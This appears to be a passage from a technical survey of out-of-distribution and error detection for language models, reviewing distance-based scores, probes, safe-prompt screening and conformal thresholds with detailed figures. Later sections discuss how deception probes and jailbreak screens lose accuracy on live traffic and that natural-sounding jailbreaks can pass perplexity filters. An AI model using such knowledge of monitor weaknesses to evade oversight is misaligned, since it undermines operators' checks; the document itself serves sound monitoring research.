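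Scoring answers takes more compute, because the system has to generate an answer before it can decide whether to reject the question. To score the answer given the question, the system can reuse the fine-tuned model's probabilities from generation, so only the base model needs another pass. Scoring the answer alone takes a new pass through both models, because removing the question changes every prediction. If a provider offers only the fine-tuned model's text output, the operator cannot compute any of these scores.

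The ratio works best when fine-tuning has a narrow target, such as contracts or a fixed set of requests. A general assistant has no obvious reference model, because its developers want it to handle almost any subject and the base model's broad distribution is already close to that target. If the two distributions were identical, r(x) would be zero for every input. In practice, the ratio would mostly reflect what fine-tuning changed, such as the format and tone of a conversation, so an input on an unfamiliar subject could go undetected if it followed the usual format.

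Even with a narrow target, the ratio detects out-of-distribution text rather than high loss, so an operator who wants to know where the model predicts badly would have to track the raw loss separately.

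## Distance from training embeddings in summarization and translation

An operator who can read a model's hidden states can measure how far a new input's hidden states are from those of the training data, instead of comparing the likelihoods of two models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) does this for models that generate an output from an input, such as a summary of an article or a translation of a sentence.

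### The summarizer's confidence in its own output

The summarizer was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with summaries that are usually one sentence long. The obvious OOD score to try was output perplexity, the perplexity of the summary under the model that generated it.

Ren and colleagues tested whether this score could distinguish BBC articles from text in five other datasets. Two of these, CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, which covers 38 publications, are near shifts because they also contain news. The other three, Reddit stories and the casual conversations in ForumSum and SAMSum, are far shifts.

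On CNN/DailyMail, output perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, meaning the model was usually a little more confident when summarizing these articles than the BBC ones. For some CNN articles, its whole summary was "All images are copyrighted". Averaging the perplexity over ten runs, each with a random part of the network switched off, raised the AUROC only to 0.497 and took ten times the computation.

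### Fitting a Gaussian to the embeddings

PEGASUS has an encoder that reads the article and a decoder that writes the summary. Ren and colleagues average the encoder's final-layer hidden states over all the article's tokens to get one vector, the input embedding. They average the decoder's final-layer hidden states over the summary's tokens to get the output embedding.

They then fit a Gaussian distribution to the input embeddings of 10,000 XSum training articles. A Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding z is

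MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Strictly speaking, MD(z) is a squared distance. It counts a step in a direction where the training embeddings vary little as longer than an equal step in a direction where they vary a lot. It is also a density estimate, because −log p(z) under the Gaussian equals half MD(z) plus a constant.

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to embeddings of general text:

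RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z).

For summarization, the general text was 10,000 examples from C4, a large crawl of English web pages. Half of RMD is the logarithm of the ratio of the background density to the training density, plus a constant. RMD is therefore a likelihood ratio like the one between a base model and a fine-tuned model, but over embeddings instead of tokens.

For outputs, Ren and colleagues fit the training Gaussian to the embeddings of the human-written summaries and the background Gaussian to the embeddings of summaries that the model wrote for C4 pages. This requires no reference summaries for the C4 pages. The model's summaries of unfamiliar pages also tend to be defective, which makes them differ more from good ones.

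### A two-dimensional example

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates or more, but two are enough to show how the distances behave. Suppose the training embeddings have mean (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along x and 0.25 along y. The background has mean (0, 2), with variances of 4 and 1. Then

MD = x²/4 + 4y² and MD₀ = x²/4 + (y − 2)².

| Text | Embedding | Straight-line distance from the training mean | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
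|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BBC article | (1, 0.25) | 1.03 | 0.50 | 3.31 | −2.81 |
| Unusual BBC article | (6, 0) | 6.00 | 9.00 | 13.00 | −4.00 |
| Chat transcript | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 6.25 | 0.56 | 5.69 |
| Corrupted file | (20, 0) | 20.00 | 100.00 | 104.00 | −4.00 |

By straight-line distance, the transcript is almost as close as the ordinary article. Its Mahalanobis distance is much larger, because BBC articles hardly vary along y, but the unusual BBC article's is larger still. The relative distance ranks these three texts correctly because all kinds of text vary equally along x, so the term x²/4 cancels and only y matters.

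Because of the same cancellation, relative distance fails to detect the corrupted file. The file is far from everything, but it is equally far from both Gaussians, and its relative distance is the same as that of a genuine BBC article. Plain Mahalanobis distance would easily detect it. An operator can compute both, since computing the relative distance already requires the Mahalanobis distance.

Ren and colleagues read a negative RMD as a sign that a text is in-domain. But zero is only a rough boundary, because the constant depends on each Gaussian's spread. In this example, the two densities are equal at an RMD of 1.39.

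They also tried a simpler method, a logistic regression trained to distinguish training embeddings from background embeddings. If the two Gaussians had the same covariance, RMD would reduce to this kind of classifier, with a flat boundary. With different covariances, the boundary can curve or split. In the example, RMD is negative only between y = −2 and y = 2/3, so a text at (0, −3) counts as foreign. A logistic regression, with its single straight boundary, would score that text as extremely familiar because it lies on the side away from the background.

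### Results on summaries

The table gives AUROCs for detecting each foreign dataset.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Classifier, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
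| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Every embedding score did well on the far shifts, so CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom are more useful for comparing the scores. On these two datasets, background data helped most with input embeddings, where MD alone reached only 0.651 on CNN/DailyMail. Output embeddings did much better even without background data. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from human-written ones.

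The classifier had the best AUROC on both news sets, but its scores for foreign news and conversations largely overlapped. Relative distance scores for foreign news fell between those for BBC articles and conversations. This ordering is useful to an operator who is willing to summarize a CNN article but not a chat log.

### Why every method missed the legal text

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a small Transformer on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a translation benchmark. They fitted each Gaussian to 100,000 examples and took the background examples from ParaCrawl, a web crawl of translated sentences.

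The relative distance on inputs again worked well on text of a clearly different kind. Its AUROC, with that of output perplexity in parentheses, was 0.957 (0.657) on verses of the Koran, 0.959 (0.343) on IT documents, 0.969 (0.359) on film subtitles and 0.943 (0.633) on noisy Reddit comments.

On legal text, every method was near or below chance. The best, plain Mahalanobis distance on inputs, had an AUROC of 0.511. The relative distance had 0.389 on inputs and 0.355 on outputs, and perplexity had 0.392. When Ren and colleagues replaced the background with sentences from C4, the AUROC of the relative distance on inputs fell to 0.269.

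Ren and colleagues tried to explain the low AUROCs on legal text by measuring how much its wording overlapped with the training data. Of the distinct words in the legal set, 48.8% also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out text from the training source. They also combined the overlap of single words with that of sequences of two, three and four words. This combined overlap was 7.7% for law and 8.3% for the held-out text, but no more than 5.1% for any other test set. The legal text was labelled OOD because it came from a different collection, but its wording resembled the training data. They say only that this similarity might contribute to the low AUROCs.

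The translator also did best on the legal text, where its translations scored 0.781 on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 on the held-out text. A detector that flagged the legal sentences would have matched the labels but blocked the model's best translations.

### Choosing which outputs to show

An operator may not want to refuse every out-of-distribution input. In selective generation, the system instead shows an output only if its predicted quality is high enough.

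Paid raters graded 100 summaries from each of four datasets. On a scale where 1 is best, the averages were 0.698 for BBC articles, 0.624 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.450 for Reddit and 0.376 for SAMSum. Withholding only the Reddit and SAMSum summaries, half of the total, would raise the overall average from 0.537 to 0.661. Withholding CNN/DailyMail as well would raise it only to 0.698, and the system would then produce no summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, which it summarizes almost as well as BBC articles, the kind it was trained on.

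In translation, out-of-distribution text could score higher on quality than in-distribution text. The relative distance detected the news articles in newstest2014 as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 0.798, yet their translations had a BLEURT score of 0.731, compared with 0.674 for the held-out in-distribution text. The held-out text scored slightly higher on BLEU, an older measure based on matching phrases, at 41.8 compared with 39.8.

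Ren and colleagues predicted output quality by combining perplexity with the relative distance. Their simplest method ranks all outputs on each score, converts the ranks to percentiles and adds them. An output at the 40th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance gets 135, so the system withholds it before one at the 80th and 30th, which gets 110. A deployed system would need a stored list of past scores to rank against. They also fitted a linear regression, which gave similar results but requires a sample of outputs scored automatically against reference outputs.

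The next table shows how well each score ordered outputs by quality, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated orders and 1 for identical ones. The human ratings measure quality for summaries, and BLEURT measures it for translations. The relative distance uses output embeddings for summaries and input embeddings for translations.

| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all datasets | Translations, training source only | Translations, all datasets |
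|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of percentiles | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

For BBC articles, distance hardly predicted quality, and perplexity did better. On SAMSum, the correlation between perplexity and quality fell to 0.068, although that figure is imprecise because it is based on 100 rated summaries. Over all datasets together, the combination of distance and perplexity predicted quality better than either measure alone.

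Much of the gain comes from recognizing which dataset a text belongs to. Among the Koran verses alone, the relative distance had a correlation of −0.071 with translation quality. Adding it to perplexity lowered the correlation from 0.222 to 0.161 on those verses and from 0.225 to 0.154 on IT documents. An operator whose out-of-domain inputs all come from one such dataset would do better with perplexity alone.

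Ren and colleagues then plotted quality against the abstention rate, the share of outputs the system withholds. At each rate, they removed the outputs with the worst scores and averaged the quality of the rest. The combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every rate, for both summaries and translations. Among the single scores, distance beat perplexity at almost every rate for summaries. For translations, distance beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of outputs.

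For summaries, the area under these curves rose from 0.458 with perplexity to 0.478 with the sum of percentiles. For translations, it rose from 0.627 to 0.647. These areas are useful only for comparing scores. The summary areas are below the average rating of 0.537 when nothing is withheld, so they cannot be averages over the full range of abstention rates.

Abstaining by combined score also withheld outputs from the datasets in a sensible order. It withheld Reddit and SAMSum summaries first and kept almost all of the BBC and CNN/DailyMail summaries until the abstention rate passed 30%. In translation, it withheld the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles early and kept the legal text almost to the end. Within CNN/DailyMail, two of the three summaries with the worst combined scores were the copyright notice.

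### Weighting tokens instead of averaging them

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, argue that averaging a text's token embeddings discards the information needed to detect out-of-distribution texts. In their toy example, every in-distribution text has one token embedding near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every out-of-distribution text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

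AP-OOD, short for attention pooling, learns a set of direction vectors w and gives more weight to the tokens that point along each one. For a text with token embeddings zᵢ, it computes

s(w) = Σ aᵢ (w · zᵢ), where aᵢ = exp(β w · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β w · zⱼ).

It computes the same quantity over all training tokens together and sums the squared differences over all directions. The constant β controls how much more weight matching tokens get. When β = 0, all tokens count equally, and the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance for texts of the same length.

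In the toy example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a familiar text, the two tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018 and s(w) is 1.93. In a foreign text, both dot products are 0, so s(w) is 0. The squared difference from the training value is 3.72 for the foreign text and 0 for the familiar one. With β = 0, s(w) would be 0 for both texts.

Training adjusts the directions so that familiar texts have small distances, and an extra term stops the vectors from shrinking to zero. The language model does not change. Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 training texts and repeated most of the earlier tests, leaving out ForumSum because its creators had retracted it.

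The table shows results on CNN/DailyMail with input embeddings. The last column is the share of foreign articles that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of BBC articles. The background examples come from C4.

| Method | Background examples | AUROC | Foreign articles that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 0.690 | 92% |
| AP-OOD | 0 | 0.975 | 13% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 10,000 | 0.814 | 63% |
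| Classifier | 10,000 | 0.995 | 1.8% |
| AP-OOD | 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.05% |

AP-OOD therefore has a large advantage only over methods that have no background data. Once an operator has 10,000 web pages, logistic regression on averaged embeddings does almost as well. Even the version of AP-OOD with no background examples used some C4 text to choose its settings.

Some baselines scored very differently in the two papers. Mahalanobis distance on output embeddings had an AUROC of 0.944 on CNN/DailyMail in the original tests and 0.627 in the repeat. Ren and colleagues fitted the underlying Gaussian to human-written summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues describe using embeddings from the model's own generation, which may explain part of the difference. In translation, the AUROC of output perplexity on IT documents rose from 0.343 to 0.913. Both teams used the same architecture and training corpus,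 but one trained for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000. Whether output perplexity works may depend heavily on the particular translation model.

The translation results were weak overall. With output embeddings, AP-OOD missed 70% of out-of-distribution sentences on average, compared with 77% for perplexity. On legal text, AP-OOD's AUROC was 0.574.

Ren and colleagues expected their method to carry over to decoder-only models, which include most current language models. Hofmann and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance and AP-OOD on one such model, Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, a broad public text collection. Over five kinds of out-of-distribution text, AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.867 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.678. Perplexity on the received text, which uses the true tokens, had 0.776. On posts from the forum 4chan, Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.353, well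 below chance. The test did not include the relative distance, which might have corrected this. When AP-OOD accepted 95% of in-distribution text, it also accepted 56% of out-of-distribution text on average.

The scores take little time to compute. For a batch of 32 articles of 512 tokens on one A100 graphics processor, the Mahalanobis distance took 0.5 milliseconds, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds and the PEGASUS encoder took 28 milliseconds. Generating the summaries took about 35 seconds. A monitor that uses input embeddings can reject an article before the model summarizes it.

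The reference data are harder to obtain. With embeddings of 1,024 coordinates, the relative distance cannot be computed from fewer than 1,024 examples because the background covariance cannot be inverted. For large language models, Hofmann and colleagues point out that the training data are often secret and so broad that it is difficult to find anything outside them. Such models also go through several phases of training on different data, so it is unclear which distribution should count as familiar.

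### Distances inside the output layer

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference data. It treats each next-token prediction as a classification. The model's last layer has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for every token c, and the predicted class is the token with the highest w_c · z + b_c, where z is the final hidden state.

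One of their scores, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before another token won. For the winning token ĉ and an alternative c, the approximate distance is

D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c) · z + b_ĉ − b_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖.

The score divides this by the distance of z from the mean training hidden state, then averages the result over the k strongest alternatives and over all tokens in the answer. A low value means the model was close to choosing other tokens.

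Suppose there are two tokens with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), no biases and a training mean at the origin. For z = (3, 1), the distance is 2/√2 = 1.41, and dividing by the length of z gives an fDBD score of 0.45. For z = (6, 2), which has the same direction, the distance and the length both double, so the score is still 0.45. But the probability of the top token rises from 0.88 to 0.98, so perplexity would indicate greater confidence.

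Calculating the training mean normally requires the training data. Liu and colleagues instead use the point at which the values for all tokens vary least, which they calculate from the last layer's weights and biases. In models without biases, this point is the origin. Their other score, NCI, measures how closely z aligns with the winning token's weight vector. It worked better with this substitute (AUROC 0.661) than with a mean estimated from the task's own training questions (0.628).

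Their experiments test detection of wrong answers, not of out-of-distribution inputs. The table gives AUROCs for commonsense questions (CSQA), math word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA). They chose k separately for each model and task, using questions with known answers.

| Model and score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
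| Llama 3.2 3B, fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fDBD | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

fDBD beat output perplexity in all six cases, though AQuA has only 254 questions, so a gap of three points there could be chance. The extra computation was negligible: generation took 32.7 milliseconds per token with fDBD and 31.9 without it. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink on tasks such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

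Because these scores use no reference data, they cannot show whether an input is unlike the model's training data. If a model continues an unfamiliar text with high confidence, it will be far from its decision boundaries and the input will look safe.

### Using safe prompts as the reference

An operator without access to the training data can measure distance from a different reference set. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public instruction datasets and treats any input far from them as a possible threat. Its system, T3, never trains on harmful examples.

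T3 turns each prompt into unit-length vectors with three separate embedding models instead of using the monitored model's hidden states, so it also works with a model whose interface returns only text. In a preliminary comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, straight-line distance from the mean safe embedding had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944.

The full system replaces the single Gaussian with nearest neighbours. Around each reference prompt it draws a ball just large enough to hold that prompt's k nearest neighbours in the reference set, and around each new prompt a ball that holds its k nearest neighbours among the other new prompts. It then computes four features:

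- precision, whether the new prompt falls inside any reference prompt's ball;
- density, the number of those balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of reference prompts;
- recall, the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball;
- coverage, whether that ball contains any reference prompt at all.

With three embedding models, this gives twelve numbers per prompt. T3 fits a density model or a one-class classifier to the numbers for safe prompts and flags new prompts whose numbers are unusual.

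Recall and coverage, as defined, depend on which other prompts are in the batch. If many similar attacks arrive together, each one's neighbours are other attacks, so its ball is small and probably contains no safe prompt. A lone attack among ordinary prompts has a larger ball, which may contain several safe prompts. An operator who screens prompts one at a time would need a fixed batch to compare each prompt against.

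Ganguly and colleagues report that, at a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful texts, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts in the test with OffensEval, a collection of offensive language, and 3.5% in the test with Davidson, a hate-speech dataset. The best competing methods flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. Ganguly and colleagues also report that one model built from English prompts kept its performance in more than 14 languages, and that checking an answer every 20 tokens during generation added less than 6% to the running time.

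In these tests, the harmful texts came from each benchmark, while the safe ones were held-out prompts from the instruction collections. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing that a hateful post is not an instruction, without detecting the hate. Testing on harmless posts from the same sources would show how much this affects the scores. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 produced 75% fewer wrongful refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, which is some evidence that T3 does more than recognize a text's source.

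They also argue that attacks must deviate from natural language and are therefore out-of-distribution. But some human-written jailbreaks are worded naturally enough to pass perplexity filters, although their embeddings can still reflect an unusual subject or request.

The 40,000 reference prompts determine what counts as normal. If a company's customers mostly paste in error logs or contracts, T3 would flag much of its ordinary traffic unless the company checked such texts for attacks and added them to the reference set. The company would have to do this again each time customers found a new use for the product.

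## Probes that read hidden states before an answer is written

The Mahalanobis distance flags a hidden state that is unusual in any direction, even one unrelated to errors. A probe is a small model that learns from labelled examples which directions predict errors. It can give a score as soon as the language model has processed the prompt.

### How a developer trains a probe

1. Run the language model over stored documents or questions that come with their true continuations or answers.
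2. Save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, such as the last token of each question.
3. Label each saved state, for example with the loss on the true next token, or with 1 if the model's answer was wrong and 0 if it was right.
4. Fit a small model that predicts the label from the hidden state.
5. At run time, apply the small model to new hidden states, which have no labels yet.

Only the labelling in step 3 uses an oracle signal, so the finished probe gives a deployable one. A linear probe for errors computes

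score = σ(w · z + b),

where z is the hidden state, w and b are the fitted parameters, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To predict loss instead, a developer leaves out σ and fits by ordinary regression.

The hidden states of Pythia-6.9B have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear probe on them has 4,097 parameters and takes about 4,000 multiplications to compute a score. The model takes about 7 billion multiplications to process one token. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, cite a 2025 probe by McKenzie and colleagues that rivalled fine-tuned language models as monitors while using up to a million times less computation.

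An even simpler probe, which needs no fitting, subtracts the mean hidden state of the safe examples from that of the risky ones and scores each new state by its dot product with the difference. Suppose the risky states average (3, 1) and the safe ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so an average risky state scores 6 and an average safe one scores 2. A state at (1, 40) also scores 2, although it is unlike anything in training, because the probe ignores the second coordinate, whose average is the same for both groups. Measuring the state's distance from the training data would catch it.

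The training label determines what a probe can detect. A probe trained on loss learns to predict high loss both on random digits and on facts the model has failed to learn. By the theorem on loss prediction, it can predict loss better than the model's entropy does only where the model is miscalibrated. An operator deciding whether to pass an input to a stronger model needs to know only whether that model would be less uncertain.

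### Telling ignorance from irreducible uncertainty

A small model may have the same next-token entropy after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which only one country name correctly completes, and after "Vänern is", which could continue in many ways. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model's hidden states differ between such cases.

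They used a larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution, much as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did to estimate the reducible part of the loss. When the small model is uncertain, they call its uncertainty ignorance if the larger model is confident and treat it as irreducible if the larger model is also uncertain. The label is therefore the larger model's entropy, and the true next token serves only as context for later predictions.

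In the main experiment, they kept only tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. A token counted as knowable if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and as unknowable if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They dropped all tokens in between. The narrow band matters because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so over all tokens the small model's entropy alone would have predicted the larger model's fairly well.

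They also balanced the two classes separately for each preceding token. Otherwise a probe could have scored well just by learning that predictions after a full stop are usually uncertain. They took the training text from Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data ended, since a larger model can be confident about an old article because it has memorized it.

The table gives AUROCs for linear probes on a middle layer of the small model. All of them were trained on Wikipedia alone.

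| Small and larger model | Entropy, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The small model's entropy was bound to do badly within a band where it could vary by at most one bit. Still, the probes captured a lot of information that entropy missed, and much of it carried over to code and parliamentary proceedings. Probes trained on labels from the 30B model scored only a few points lower when tested on labels from the 65B model.

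The gap between the classes made the task easier than it would be in real use. With a single cut-off at 1 bit instead of a gap, the probe's AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell to 0.83, compared with 0.58 for entropy. Near the cut-off, the probe was right about half the time.

Natural class frequencies reduce the probes' performance more. Within the 2-to-3-bit band, the larger model is confident on few tokens. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a probe with one hidden layer to estimate the larger model's entropy on unbalanced text, then flagged tokens with an estimate below 1 bit. About 70% of the flags were correct, but the probe found only 14% of the tokens on which the larger model was confident. A linear probe found 2%. When they gave these rare tokens more weight in training and penalized underestimates, the probe with a hidden layer found 27% of them, but fewer than half of its flags were correct.

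The class labeled unknowable also includes facts that neither model has learned. A more serious problem for a monitor is that the experiment excludes tokens on which the small model is confidently wrong, because their entropy is very low. Ahdritz and colleagues assume that such errors are rare in a well-calibrated model. Their results therefore show that a probe can distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, but leave open whether it can detect a mistake the model makes confidently.

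They also tried a method that needs no training. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, it builds a new prompt from the original prompt, the candidate token, a document separator and the original prompt again. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, it should copy the candidate token, and its entropy should fall. If many continuations are possible, one example should change the entropy little. The score is the lowest entropy over the candidates.

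For LLaMA 7B and 30B, this score had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for ordinary entropy. It failed on Pythia models, which tended to copy the hint whatever the prompt. The method also adds a pass over a doubled prompt for every candidate, which takes far more compute than a probe.

### Predicting a wrong answer from the question

For a question-answering system, a probe's label can be whether the whole answer is wrong. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained linear probes to predict wrong answers from the hidden state at position 0, after the model has read the question and before it has produced any answer token. They compared the probes with output confidence, calculated from the probabilities of all the tokens in the finished answer.

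| Model | Questions answered correctly | Probe at position 0 | Probe at position 4 | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.752 |

The probe's AUROCs at position 0 are modest, and in the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, it was no better than guessing. Choosing the best layer and position for each model raised the AUROC to 0.726 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.671 for Qwen2.5-7B, but output confidence still had a higher AUROC in both models. The probe's largest shortfall relative to output confidence in the paper's results table is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the paper's abstract gives 0.157.

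Roy and colleagues give only weak evidence for their suggestion that in larger models the signal is strongest before the answer begins. The drop from position 0 to position 4 had a p-value of 0.012 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.038 for Qwen2.5-7B. They state that the first result survives a Holm correction for multiple tests, but with seven tests the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

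They also tried to correct wrong answers by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states, at six strengths in each of the seven models. This corrected no answers, which is surprising because one would expect even random changes to correct a few, so the intervention may have been faulty. Either way, an operator alerted by such a probe would need another response, such as looking up documents or declining to answer.

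Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, got better results by changing both the label and the probe. The usual label comes from a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely token. But a model can answer a question correctly that way and still be wrong in six out of ten sampled answers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sample ten answers at temperature 1 and use the share of wrong ones as the label, which is 0.6 in this example. With ten samples, this share is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15.

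Their probe also learns how much weight to give each token in the question. Like AP-OOD, it gives more weight to tokens whose hidden states point along a learned direction. It then applies a linear probe to the weighted average of the hidden states. Unlike AP-OOD, it learns the direction from error labels, together with the linear probe.

They tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

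| Signal | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, before the answer | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.577 |
| Attention probe, label from one answer | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.622 |
| Attention probe, label from ten answers | 0.780 | 0.729 | 0.650 |
| Entropy averaged over the written answer | 0.674 | 0.566 | 0.587 |
| Attention probe, after the answer, label from ten | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.715 |

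Reading the question selectively, as the attention probe does, helped more than switching to ten-answer labels. The attention probe trained on those labels beat the entropy of the finished answer in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, even though it ran before the answer existed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, using the finished answer helped considerably. Two of the HotpotQA results are identical to the last digit for both kinds of label, which is unlikely for separately trained probes, so the benefit of the ten-answer labels is less certain there.

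These results do not necessarily contradict those of Roy and colleagues. The entropy baseline was weak for some models, with an AUROC of only 0.51 on SQuAD for Llama 2 7B, and Roy and colleagues had just 400 training questions in each round. Neither paper compares probes with the entropy of the model's prediction for the first answer token, which is available at the same time as the probe's score and needs no training. Without that comparison, neither paper shows how much a probe adds to what the model already outputs.

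Sampling and grading ten answers for each training question takes far more work than running the finished probe. Errors in automatic grading also become errors in the labels. Middle layers were often among the most informative, so a system could use the trained probe to reject a question before the model finishes its forward pass.

### What a probe loses on new kinds of input

Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for every model and dataset. They cite 2025 work by Orgad and colleagues, whose error detectors failed to generalize across datasets. A probe may have learned cues that mark difficult questions in one dataset but can be absent from another.

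Bajwa and Poesio measured this problem on Llama 3.1 8B, using probes for other properties. One set of five probes detected high-stakes conversations, in which bad advice could do serious harm. These probes were trained on single prompts written by GPT-4o, then tested on 2,984 conversations between people and an assistant. Their AUROCs were 0.885 to 0.996 on held-out synthetic prompts, but each was 0.20 to 0.28 lower on the conversations, where the best reached 0.774. The two probes that read only the last token fell to about 0.69, since the evidence that a conversation is high-stakes can be anywhere in it.

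The performance of their deception probes depended heavily on the format of the data. In the training data, a system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive, and the answer was worded the same in both cases. Every probe scored at least 0.948 on held-out examples of this kind, and four of the five scored above 0.95 on a small test set built in the same way. In role-play scenarios where the honest and deceptive answers were worded differently, the best probe scored only 0.706.

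Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their model was too small, since the probe by McKenzie and colleagues reached about 0.96 on the same conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model. But they also cite that team's comparison of model sizes, where the same probe scored 0.887 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 with a 70-billion-parameter one. If that difference is typical, model size explains only a small part of the gap. The amount of training data, the choice of layer and the handling of formatting tokens could also contribute.

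The labels in these tests are for stakes and deception, so the results do not directly measure how well a loss probe would transfer. They do show that a near-perfect score on held-out data of the same kind as the training data can be a poor guide to performance on live traffic.

### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a probe's threshold from a sample of inputs the probe should accept. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a linear probe that rejects requests outside a service's scope, such as a medical question sent to a shop's assistant.

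Suppose an operator scores 999 valid requests and wants to reject at most 1% of future valid requests. The threshold is the 990th score, counting up from the lowest. If the next valid request comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the probe.

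The 1% is an average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. For a particular sample of 999, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a rate of 1.3% would not be unusual. Stricter limits need more examples. With 999 requests and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, so one odd request can raise it substantially.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A probe that outputs random numbers satisfies it by rejecting 1% of valid requests, but it catches only 1% of invalid ones.

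One experiment in SCOPE shows that a score can rank foreign texts above most valid ones and still reject none of them. The valid texts were newsgroup posts, and the foreign texts were sentence pairs from a reasoning benchmark. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 but rejected none of the sentence pairs, because they scored higher than most posts but did not pass the threshold. A linear probe trained on a different foreign dataset had a lower AUROC, 0.75, but rejected 40% of the sentence pairs.

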